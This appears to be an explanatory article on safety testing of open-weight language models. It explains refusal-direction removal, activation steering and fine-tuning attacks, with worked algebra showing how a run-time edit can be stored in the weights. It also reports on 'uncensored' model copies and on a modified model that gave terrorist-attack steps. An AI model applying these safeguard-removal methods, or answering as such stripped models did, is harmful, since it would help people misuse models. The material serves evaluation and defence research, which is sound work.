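# Whether safety evaluations of open-weight AI models should assume attackers who edit activations at inference time

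## Open weights, activations and threat models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The weights are the numbers produced by training, and together with a fairly short program they make up the whole model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, arranges release options on a scale. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, customers can send it requests over the internet, or train it further on their own examples through a service the company runs. Beyond that, the weights are public, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Such models are often called "open source", though most developers who publish weights do not release the training code and data.

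Public weights let researchers study a model closely, and let a hospital or a small firm run one without sending its data elsewhere. They also let anyone who runs the model edit its activations while it is producing an answer, in addition to prompting or retraining it. Developers who test a model for dangerous uses before release have to assume some kind of attacker, and whether they should assume one who edits activations remains unsettled.

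### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user types "Write a phishing email that pretends to come from a bank." The software splits the sentence into about a dozen tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a table to convert each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between the tokens and adds a correction to every list. In later layers, the list at the last position reflects the whole request, including that it is for an email, that it involves a bank and, if safety training has worked, that the model should decline it. The model uses the final version of this list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, perhaps "I", appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token, perhaps "can't". A full answer takes hundreds of these rounds, and each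 new token depends on the ones before it.

Those lists of numbers are the activations. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token between them, so a dozen tokens produce about 1.6 million activations in a single pass, without counting the intermediate steps inside each layer. Another request would produce other activations. The 8 billion weights stay the same for both. In symbols, for one layer *l*:

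*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *F*(*h*ₗ ; *W*ₗ)

Here *h* stands for the activations, *W* for the layer's weights and *F* for the calculation that combines them. Weight tampering changes *W*, and the change stays in the stored file. Inference-time tampering leaves *W* alone and alters *h* as it passes through the layers, either for one request or for as long as the altered program is running. Customers of a closed service can't access *W* or *h* directly, because the provider's servers compute *h* and send back only text. Whoever runs an open-weight model has both in the memory of their own machine. This gives them white-box access, which means they can read and change weights and activations as well as see inputs and outputs.

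### Safeguards outside and inside the model

On a closed service, several safeguards outside the model's weights can stop the phishing request. A filter may block it before it reaches the model, another may block the answer, and staff who monitor accounts may ban a customer who keeps trying. A developer can publish its filters alongside an open-weight model, but the person who runs the model decides whether to use them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call such external tools trivial to disable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists monitoring, classifiers and user bans among the measures that developers cannot apply universally after release (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Published filters still catch accidents and stop people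 who would not know how to remove the filters.

That leaves the safeguards inside the weights. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but most of the knowledge needed to answer them remains in the model. Unlearning is further training meant to remove specific knowledge. With data filtering, the developer removes material such as papers on enhancing pathogens before training, so that the model never learns from it. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* groups these together as defences that users cannot easily separate from the model.

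Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering are hard to separate, but they differ a good deal in how easily they can be undone. Refusal training leaves the underlying ability in place, and AISI describes it as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. Unlearning and filtering target the ability itself. In joint work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training. But Casper and colleagues note that one implementation of filtering did not work in gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight release, so the result probably depends on how thoroughly a developer filters and on the subject. Users can also supply the knowledge that filtering left out. Casper and colleagues describe a model trained without biological-threat material that could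 still answer questions about it when given a textbook or scientific paper to read from.

### Why nobody can recall a release

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Users could not keep the withdrawn version because every copy was on servers that OpenAI controlled. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. If it had shown a similar problem, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

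Removing a model from hosting sites helps a little. *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a determined person can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Similarly, a developer can issue a correction but cannot make anyone install it, especially not the person whose misuse prompted it.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, faced this problem in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find security flaws in software. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls and gave selected security partners access. It acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it then published all 320 billion parameters under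 the permissive MIT licence. Z.ai could have changed the model or stopped its release in response to what testers found in those two weeks, but it can only apply later findings to its next model. Pre-release tests therefore have to cover more than the attacks in common use at the time, because people will also be able to use attacks invented later on the published weights.

### Threat models and the four points of attack

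No test can cover every conceivable attacker, so testers need to specify a threat model, which is a description of the goal, access, skill and budget of the attacker they have in mind.

A threat model for open-weight AI needs to specify what the attacker wants and can access beyond the weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studies an attacker who can read and rewrite a model's entire weight file and wants to pass the altered copy to unsuspecting users, for example through a compromised publishing account. That attacker cannot see the victims' queries or the model's answers and activations, because the victims run the model themselves. In misuse, the attacker runs the model and has full access to its internals, including its activations. Safeguards can also be weakened by someone with no harmful goal. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025)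 test for both a malicious user who fine-tunes a model on harmful examples and a well-meaning one who fine-tunes it on harmless data, accidentally weakens its refusals and then publishes the result.

Attackers may need little skill or money to remove a model's safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to do this themselves. But Casper and colleagues report that people have openly shared thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, so one competent person can do the work for everyone who downloads the result. Casper and colleagues also estimate that even an attack that takes thousands of fine-tuning steps may need only minutes and tens of dollars, though they leave open whether obtaining suitable training data would cost more.

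Access is where threat models for open-weight systems differ most. An attacker can act at four places between the request and the answer.

| Point of attack | What the attacker changes | Access it takes | Possible on a closed service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The wording of the request | Any access at all | Yes |
| The opening of the answer | The first words of the reply (prefilling) | Control over how the reply begins | On some |
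| The activations | The intermediate numbers, during a run | The weights, on a machine the attacker controls | Normally not |
| The weights | The stored parameters | The weights, or a fine-tuning service | Only through a fine-tuning service |

Prefilling works because each token shapes the ones that follow. If the reply to the phishing request already begins with words of agreement, a refusal becomes less likely. Dombrowski and colleagues class prefilling with prompting as an attack on the model's input, but it needs separate treatment here because anyone who runs a model can do it, whereas a closed provider can block it.

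They also write that changes to weights and to internal states threaten only open-weight models. This is a little too strong for weights, because some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) counts such services among the targets of fine-tuning attacks. Of the four, only editing activations is normally limited to people who hold the weights, even though some activation edits are exactly equivalent to weight edits.

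Finding an attack can require more access to a model than using it. Some adversarial prompts come from a search that reads the model's internals, but the finished prompt is ordinary text that anyone can paste. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) reviews evidence that white-box attacks can outperform the best black-box ones, and that some also work on other models, occasionally unrelated ones. Attacks developed on open weights can therefore put closed models at risk too.

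A safeguard that otherwise works can fail if its designers misjudge what access attackers will have. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* examines defences whose designers assumed that an attacker would have to fine-tune the model to introduce harmful capabilities. The defences were vulnerable to prefilling and to refusal ablation, which suppresses a model's internal signal for refusing. Both attacks were already well known, and neither involves fine-tuning.

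### Capability and robustness

A safety test can measure a model's capability, meaning what it is able to do, or its robustness, meaning whether its safeguards hold when somebody tries to get past them. A model that contains no information about nerve agents and never refuses questions about them does badly on a robustness test but may still be harmless. If a model contains a great deal of that information and reliably refuses to share it, it is safe for as long as it keeps refusing.

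Dombrowski and colleagues measure capability and robustness separately and then combine them. For capability, they use a multiple-choice benchmark of nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which are proxies for dangerous knowledge but not dangerous themselves. They count the letter from A to D that the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so they get a result even when the model's most likely response would have been a refusal. For robustness, they ask the model 1,111 openly harmful questions and count how often it complies. They multiply accuracy by compliance to get what they call effective dangerous capability. In an invented example, a model that answers 70% of the benchmark correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests scores 0.035. If its refusals are removed so that it complies with 95%, it scores 0.665, even though it has learned nothing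 new. The difference between the two scores is the "safety gap".

The product is a rough measure. Its inventors present it as a stand-in for a benchmark of realistic dangerous requests, which to their knowledge does not exist and would be risky to publish. Picking the right option out of four demonstrates much less ability than giving workable instructions, and a model that knew nothing and always complied would score about 0.25 by guessing. Still, keeping the two factors separate lets evaluators see which of them an attack has changed.

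Published assessments do not always cover both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested both for Z.ai's model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that it could build complete software exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, and this is worth bearing in mind when they compare GLM-5.3's safeguards with those of Anthropic's models. AISI set out to measure only cyber capability in two earlier open-weight models, and safeguards hardly interfered. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again a few times. They say they probably underestimated what the models could do, since they made no special effort at elicitation, the work of bringing out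 a model's best performance.

The results of a robustness test depend almost entirely on the access that testers assume attackers have. A refusal that survives every known prompt may disappear under a small change to the activations, so a claim that safeguards hold means little unless testers specify which attackers they hold against. Capability results depend less on assumed access. Testers can measure what a model knows on a helpful-only version, which does not refuse, so it doesn't matter how an attacker would have bypassed refusals. Access affects the capability score only where tampering reaches an ability that the testers' own methods missed. This is most likely with unlearning. Dombrowski and colleagues cite work in which steering a model's activations drew out information that it had supposedly unlearned.

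Experts who agree that open-weight models need worst-case testing define the worst case differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, says that such testing requires analysing a model's harms under malicious fine-tuning, and that this is still uncommon. Casper and colleagues want a full assessment to include steering, model editing and pruning as well. Every added attack takes time and computing power to test, and some may only confirm the results of a less demanding test. The question is whether a developer about to publish weights should also test against someone who edits activations at inference time, and whether the result could change the decision to release after tests with prompts, prefilling and fine-tuning.

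## What an attacker gains by editing activations

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can already reword their requests, write the opening of the model's answers, and retrain it. Editing activations helps an attacker further only if it takes less money or effort than those methods, or does something they cannot.

### Access, skill and cost

Prompting takes the least access, but a wording that gets past one refusal may fail on the next request. Prefilling needs almost no skill and no extra computing, but it sets only the start of an answer, and the model can still go back to refusing a few sentences later. To edit activations, an attacker needs some programming ability or a program someone else has written. Once they know what to change, the edit adds several thousand multiplications per layer to a calculation of billions, so the model runs at close to its normal speed.

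The table below splits attacks on the weights into two rows, direct editing of the weight file and further training, because direct editing takes fewer resources but can achieve less.

| Point of attack | Access | Skill | Extra computing | How to undo it | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Any | Persistence, or a borrowed prompt | Little, unless a program searches for the prompt | Reword the request | Gets past some refusals; can supply documents to work from |
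| The opening of the answer | Control over how the reply begins | Very little | None | Stop prefilling | Gets past refusals that depend on the first words |
| The activations | The weights, on the attacker's machine | Programming, or someone else's program | Very little per answer | Switch the edit off, even between two requests | Weakens refusals; may bring out suppressed knowledge |
| The weights, by direct edit | The weights | The same | Minutes | Go back to the original file | The same as a fixed activation edit, in a copy that others can use |
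| The weights, by further training | The weights, or a fine-tuning service | Choosing data and training settings | Minutes to much longer | Go back to the original file | Removes refusals and can teach new material |

An attacker with the weights can undo any of these changes by going back to the original file, but run-time edits are easier to turn on and off. If an edit makes the model worse at ordinary tasks, the attacker can apply it only to requests that the model would otherwise refuse. This is more a convenience than a new capability, because someone with a modified copy can get nearly the same result by keeping the original too and choosing between them.

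### The same edit in activations and in weights

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of refusals on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, uses two common run-time edits. One adds a fixed vector, or list of numbers, to the activations, and the other removes the part that lies along a chosen direction.

Let *x* be the activations at one point in the model and *u* the chosen direction, written as a vector of length one. Removing the part of *x* that lies along *u* gives

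*x*′ = *x* − *u*(*u*·*x*)

The product *u*·*x* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It measures how much of *x* lies along *u*. If *x* = (3, 4) and *u* = (1, 0), then *u*·*x* = 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, and subtracting 3 times *u* from *x* leaves (0, 4). In a real model the lists have thousands of entries, and most entries of *u* are usually nonzero, but the arithmetic is the same. If the direction *u* carries a refusal signal, the later layers receive everything the request produced except that signal.

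An attacker can make the same change permanent. A layer writes to the activations by multiplying some internal numbers, *a*, by a weight matrix, *W*. Suppose *a* = (1, 1) and *W* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). The product *Wa* is (3, 4), the same activations as before. Removing a direction is also a matrix multiplication. The matrix is

*P* = *I* − *uu*ᵀ

where *I* is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and *uu*ᵀ is the table of products of *u*'s entries with each other. For *u* = (1, 0), *P* has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying *P* by *W* ahead of time gives a new weight matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (3, 1). This matrix turns (1, 1) into (0, 4) with no run-time edit. The two routes agree for every possible *a*, because the order of grouping makes no difference in matrix multiplication:

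*P*(*Wa*) = (*PW*)*a*

The activations at any point are the sum of what earlier parts of the model have added. For the match to be exact, the attacker has to make the same change to every part that adds to them, so that none can add anything along *u*.

A fixed added vector is simpler to store. Many calculations in neural networks have the form *Wa* + *b*, where *b* is a constant called the bias. Adding a vector *c* at run time gives *Wa* + *b* + *c*, the same result as changing the bias to *b* + *c*. Many current language models have no bias at the relevant points, so the attacker may have to add one to the model's design as well as its weight file.

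Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations and removing a component from them can give the same result on one input and different results on another. If the activations are (3, 4), adding (−3, 0) gives (0, 4), and so does removing the first component. If the activations are (5, 1), the same addition gives (2, 1) but removal gives (0, 1), because the amount removal subtracts depends on the size of that component. An attacker can still build either edit into the weights.

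*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that one direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The paper describes two ways to remove that direction, editing activations at run time and editing the stored weights, and states that they are equivalent. In an online comment, Arditi describes the weight edit as "just a nice trick" and only a small conceptual step from the run-time edit.

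In newer models, refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of model safety across languages, summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals of requests too vague to answer. Each category had its own direction, and removing one direction left other components of refusal in place.

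An attack that removes one direction may therefore leave some refusals in place. The equivalence still holds if the attacker removes several directions, because this is still multiplication by a fixed matrix, which the attacker can store in the same way. Each removal also discards some of the information available to the model. In the two-number example, removing the direction (0, 1) as well would leave (0, 0), which carries no information. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, removing ten directions leaves 4,086 directions.

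### What the equivalence leaves out

A run-time edit can also follow a rule that no fixed matrix reproduces. Suppose the attacker sets the first number to zero only when it is greater than 4. The activations (3, 4) stay as they are, while (6, 8) becomes (0, 8). A matrix that leaves (3, 4) unchanged must also leave (6, 8) unchanged, because it is the same list doubled. Adding a bias does not help, because (0, 0) must also stay unchanged, so the bias would have to be zero. A fixed matrix also cannot reproduce the attack if the attacker edits only certain tokens or searches for the best edit anew on each request.

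Wollschläger and colleagues found that they had to account for nonlinear effects to tell separate refusal mechanisms apart. This makes it more plausible that a conditional edit could work where a fixed one fails, though it doesn't show that a conditional edit would get more out of a model. An attacker can also build a conditional rule into the weights through further training, which can use the nonlinear steps between the network's matrices. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt, is an example. But training may not produce the rule the attacker intended, while a few lines of code would apply it exactly.

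Fine-tuning can add more knowledge to a model than editing activations can. Removing a direction only deletes part of what the layers have computed. Adding a vector supplies little information, since 4,096 numbers at two bytes each take up about 8 kilobytes, and a fixed vector is the same for every request. An attacker could search for a different vector each time to push the model towards a correct answer, but would need to know the answer to tell when the search had succeeded. Fine-tuning can change billions of numbers and teach a model material that was missing from its original training. Prompts can also supply such material, but only for as long as it stays in the conversation.

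Suppressing refusals is also narrow in other ways. Zhao and colleagues, as summarised in *Minionese*, found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. The activations can still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) takes this as evidence that removing refusals leaves the rest of a model's behaviour largely unchanged. The attacker gets the answer the model would have given if it had not refused, including any mistakes.

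Mistakes in a model's answers matter most to an attacker who cannot check them another way. In Russinovich's threat model, the attacker has full white-box access and can ask for as many answers as they like, but relies on the model for the hazardous facts. They can compare answers and keep the most common one, which sometimes recovers a correct procedure. Fine-tuning on verified instructions would avoid the mistakes, but an attacker who has those instructions already has most of what they wanted from the model. Fine-tuning probably adds more when the training material is general, such as a scientific literature that improves the model's knowledge of a whole subject.

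Some activation edits have drawn out knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned. This is different from adding knowledge, but a tester who saw only the model's answers before and after the edit might not be able to tell which had happened.

### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for activation edits

A developer might argue that evaluations that allow for attackers who fine-tune already account for activation edits. The algebra partly supports this, because an attacker who can set the weights to any values can produce every model that a fixed removal or addition would produce, along with many others. The change to the weights is also simple. In the example, the first row of *W* went from (1, 2) to (0, 0) and the second stayed the same. Low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and restricts training to simple changes of this kind, can make this change.

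But a fine-tuning test tries only some of the possible weights. Testers start from the model they plan to release, train it on chosen examples for a certain number of steps, and measure the result. Training changes the weights to reduce the error on those examples, and it may not reach the matrix *PW*. Some fine-tuning defences already make training slow or unstable without protecting against the direct edit.

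Casper and colleagues say that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning, although pruning, merging models and attacking activations can also weaken safeguards. They also say that researchers do not yet have a general understanding of which attacks a test needs to include and which are redundant. The equivalence settles one small part of this question, because testers who have tried a fixed removal at run time learn nothing more by trying the same removal in the weights, as long as they apply it at the same points.

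Fixed activation edits are exactly equivalent to changes in the weights, so a threat model that lets the attacker do anything with the weights includes them. A fine-tuning test may still be a poor guide to how the model would respond to these edits. Conditional edits have no such exact equivalent, and fine-tuning is a substitute for them only to the extent that training can find a good approximation.

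### What the lower cost is worth

Arditi and colleagues estimated in 2024 that removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model took less than $5 of computing. Russinovich says that editing the weights directly needs no training or curated data and takes minutes on consumer hardware. Casper and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning costs tens of dollars, so an attacker who chooses the direct edit saves less than $100. That saving would hardly matter to anyone who could afford the hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model.

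The saving could be larger for the biggest models, because training generally needs far more memory than running a model. Casper and colleagues give no model size with their estimate. Just loading GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters takes about 640 gigabytes at two bytes each, while ordinary training of all the weights commonly needs around 16 bytes per parameter, or about 5 terabytes. Low-rank adaptation avoids much of this extra memory, so the gap is often smaller. Still, some people will be able to run a very large model and edit its activations but not retrain it.

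Training data is probably not much of an obstacle for an attacker who only wants to remove refusals. Russinovich cites a reinforcement-learning method that removes them using a single unlabelled prompt. Good data for teaching a model dangerous knowledge could still be scarce and expensive, but activation edits cannot teach a model such knowledge.

Lack of skill has probably stopped more people from removing models' safeguards than lack of money has. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of modified models by the AI security company 10a Labs, reports that removing safeguards required a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when a free program reduced the work to one command. People published about 89 newly modified models a month on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in the 22 months before that change, and about 338 a month in the four and a half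 months after it. The number of people or groups producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. By early 2026, the program accounted for 54% of new modified models.

This suggests that making tampering easier increases the supply of modified models much more than saving an attacker some computing time does. The program's effect on use is less clear. 10a Labs also counted public software projects built on modified models, and their number had started to grow faster in mid-2025, several months before the program came out. The company links that growth to services that made models easier to install and run. Application developers seem to have already had enough modified models and been waiting for a convenient way to use them.

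### Modified copies in circulation

Most users of modified models never edit a model themselves. Russinovich reports that altered copies of essentially every popular open-weight model appear within days of its release. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, who accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards on their own but sees unrestricted mass distribution as a different matter.

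Estimates of how many such models exist depend on what people count:

- Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.
- Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from May, gives more than 6,000 models with suppressed refusals, compared with about 600 in 2024.
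- NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said in September that there were more than 5,000 and that none had existed in 2023.
- 10a Labs found 3,471 original modified models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies of modified models.

Uploaders tag their own models, and the tags can be missing or wrong. 10a Labs used a language model to sort its search results, and no human checked its accuracy. The counts also cover different methods, since "uncensored" can refer to a fine-tuned model or one with a suppressed refusal direction. All four sources support a figure in the thousands, but subtracting one count from another would not give a reliable growth rate.

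Some modified models are downloaded many times. An undated Hugging Face listing shows about 5,000, 62,000 and 437,000 downloads for three of them. One person or server can download the same file repeatedly, so the number of users may be much lower.

In the 10a Labs data, 61% of producers had released only one model, while three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, which are smaller and easier to run on ordinary computers. One of the three accounts later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs says copies of its 936 files remain in circulation. Taking down an original has even less effect once other people have repackaged it.

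Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access, but its policy is less clear about models modified only to stop refusing requests. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found another modified GLM-5.3 by the same creator still on the site in November, available to users who accepted certain conditions.

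Most home computers cannot run large models such as GLM-5.3. About 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs survey have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop. The modified models that are easiest to use are therefore much less capable than frontier models. Hosted services run modified models on their own machines and sell access, so users don't need powerful hardware. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes one such subscription. 10a Labs describes a larger company that commissioned a modified model from a well-known hobbyist and charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its unrestricted models. Other people then made 73 repackaged copies of the commissioned model.

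Customers of these services usually have no more access than customers of a closed model, and the company can log or block their requests. Someone who runs a downloaded copy avoids that oversight, but if they use the copy unmodified, they get only the edit its producer stored in it. Conditional edits require running the model with software that can apply them.

Counts of published models can't show how often people edit activations at run time, because these edits don't create a new model file. A private user who wants a model without refusals has little reason to edit activations when a copy with refusals already removed runs in ordinary software. Run-time editing is more useful to someone whose model resists the permanent edits already in circulation.

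### Evidence of misuse

10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 software projects it found, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their creators designed them for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. It called the rest ambiguous. A project's description shows what its creator intended, or wanted to advertise, but not whether anyone used it to cause harm.

Such models also have legitimate uses. Michigan Public reports that security researchers use them to study attacks and that police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. It calls the evidence on how people use modified models anecdotal. Better evidence would be hard to collect because developers cannot see what people ask a model on their own computers. In one of Michigan Public's examples, a user on a cybercrime forum wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended a program that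 removes the safeguards.

At an NCITE demonstration for the House Homeland Security Committee on 1 September 2026, a congressional staff member asked one of these models how to plan a terrorist attack and received step-by-step instructions. When asked whether to go ahead, the model answered yes. The exchange shows that the model no longer refused, as its producer intended. NCITE's account does not include an assessment of whether the plan would have worked.

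There is less evidence about actual terrorist use. Michigan Public mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. According to the original report, the Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*, the user posted what looked like a conversation with a hosted service in January 2026 and said that the paid version would give instructions for making explosives. Researchers from the project, a nonprofit that monitors extremist groups, asked the free version for such instructions and did not get them, but the user's claim about the paid version could still be true. The report does not identify the model behind the service or say whether anyone had modified it. The user only had to type a prompt and did not need access to the model's weights or activations.

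## What tampering tests have measured

Three studies have measured how much a model's answers change once its safeguards are gone. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tried to recover biology knowledge from models that had unlearned it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tried to make 21 models comply with harmful requests. Dombrowski and colleagues measured the safety gap in 11 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters.

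All three put far more work into changing weights than into changing activations.

| Study | Safeguard under test | Attacks on activations | Attacks on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Mainly unlearning | Two | Four: pruning and three kinds of fine-tuning |
| Hossain and colleagues | Refusals | One | Eight, all fine-tuning |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Refusals | None at run time | Refusal ablation, and fine-tuning on three datasets |

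### Recovering unlearned biology

Che and colleagues used eight methods to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model during unlearning with each method, which gave them 64 models, and added one that another team had published. They tested what each model still knew with the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Dombrowski and colleagues also use. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 0.25.

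A low score alone does not show that unlearning worked, because a model that produces gibberish also fails the biology test. The unlearning score therefore subtracts any loss of general ability from the loss of biology knowledge:

*S* = [(*B* − *B*′) − (*U* − *U*′)] / (*B* − *G*)

*B* and *B*′ are the model's accuracy on the biology questions before and after unlearning, *U* and *U*′ are its general ability before and after, and *G* is the accuracy of guessing. The original model scores 0, and a model that can only guess at hazardous biology but has lost nothing else scores 1. General ability is a weighted average of two multiple-choice exams, which count for a quarter each, and a test of written answers, which counts for half and shows whether the model is still fluent.

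The best of the eight methods was representation rerouting, which trains a model so that hazardous topics produce activations unrelated to the original ones. It lowered biology accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, and general ability from about 0.65 to 0.64. The score is the loss in biology accuracy minus the loss in general ability, divided by the loss that would bring biology accuracy down to guessing, which gives (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96.

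Che and colleagues then tried five prompt attacks on the model. Three searched automatically for effective strings of text, one used a language model to write them, and one was a prompt they wrote by hand. The best of the five raised biology accuracy from 0.26 to 0.28, so a developer who tested only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised accuracy to 0.66. Unlearning had lowered it by 0.44, so prompts recovered about 5% of the loss and tampering about 91%.

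That 0.66 is the best result from six tampering attacks, and it very probably came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points from every unlearning method that left the model usable. A single training step recovered more than 25 points on six of the eight methods. That step used biology text without hazardous content, so most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the model. Che and colleagues say 16 steps were enough to undo the best unlearning methods, though their appendix also lists runs of up to 50 steps.

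Their two activation attacks worked differently from the refusal edits described earlier. One changed the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens before they reach the first layer, and the other changed the activations at the fifth layer. For each attack, a program searched for a change that improved the model's answers on 64 practice questions, then applied that same change to every test question. If the program had searched separately for each question, it could have simply pushed the model towards the right letter, and the result would not have shown what the model knew.

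These attacks took more computation than fine-tuning because the attacker had to search for what to change, unlike someone who already has a refusal direction. Each attack took 600 forward passes through the model and 600 backward passes to work out how to improve the change. Che and colleagues report between 1 and 16 of each for fine-tuning, but the comparison is approximate because the passes varied in length. The attacks also achieved less for the effort than fine-tuning did.

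### What the attacks have in common

If a model that resists one attack tends to resist the others, testers can skip some of them. To check this, Che and colleagues made a table with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the 11 attacks, and entered in each cell how much the attack raised the model's biology accuracy. They gave more weight to models that had unlearned well. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds a few combined scores that approximately reproduce the table. For example, one score would be enough to describe two attacks that always had the same effect.

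Three combined scores, or components, accounted for 89% of the variation in the results of 11 attacks. If the attacks were unrelated and their results varied equally, three components would account for only about 27%. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks exploit related weaknesses.

The choice of which three attacks to use still matters. The prompt attacks were close to being one attack, since their results correlated with each other at between 0.78 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Tampering attacks correlated more weakly and less consistently, both with each other and with prompt attacks. The largest component mainly separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology texts from everything else. Activation attacks also resembled prompt attacks more than the two kinds of fine-tuning resembled each other. A tester who knows how a model ranks against fine-tuning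 therefore can't assume that it ranks the same way against activation attacks, even if fine-tuning usually does more damage.

### Predicting unforeseen attacks

Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering tests could indicate how well a model would resist prompts that nobody has invented yet. They borrowed the idea from engineers, who design buildings to carry several times the expected load. A model that keeps its safeguards under tampering, which is a harsher test than prompting, may also keep them under new prompts. Tampering tests would then be useful for closed models too, because developers can tamper with a model even when their customers cannot.

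Fine-tuning gave a good cautious estimate of how much knowledge prompt attacks could recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much biology knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues also ran a stricter test with a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Only the co-authors affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

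Activation attacks were too weak to serve as an upper estimate, but they helped predict which models were more vulnerable. When the two activation attacks recovered more knowledge from a model, the five prompt attacks tended to recover more as well. Pruning, which deletes the least important weights, and fine-tuning on unrelated text showed similar correlations with the prompt attacks. But only those two methods still correlated clearly with the institute's private attack, the test that most resembled an attack evaluators had not anticipated.

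Most of the 65 models are also successive versions from the same eight training runs, so they are not independent cases, and Che and colleagues avoid formal claims of statistical significance. They also checked whether a tester could learn more by adding tampering to prompt attacks. When they used four attacks to predict a model's worst result under prompting, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 with prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when the four could include tampering. Including tampering did not consistently improve predictions of the average result under prompting. Tampering results on the WMDP questions were also poor predictors of scores on a separate biology test from the institute.

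In a talk about this work, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) argued that resistance to light fine-tuning could support a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use, for a closed model. For an open-weight model, Casper made the weaker claim that such resistance could show the release was probably no worse than existing alternatives. The weaker claim is reasonable because people who download a model can fine-tune it for much longer than the testers did.

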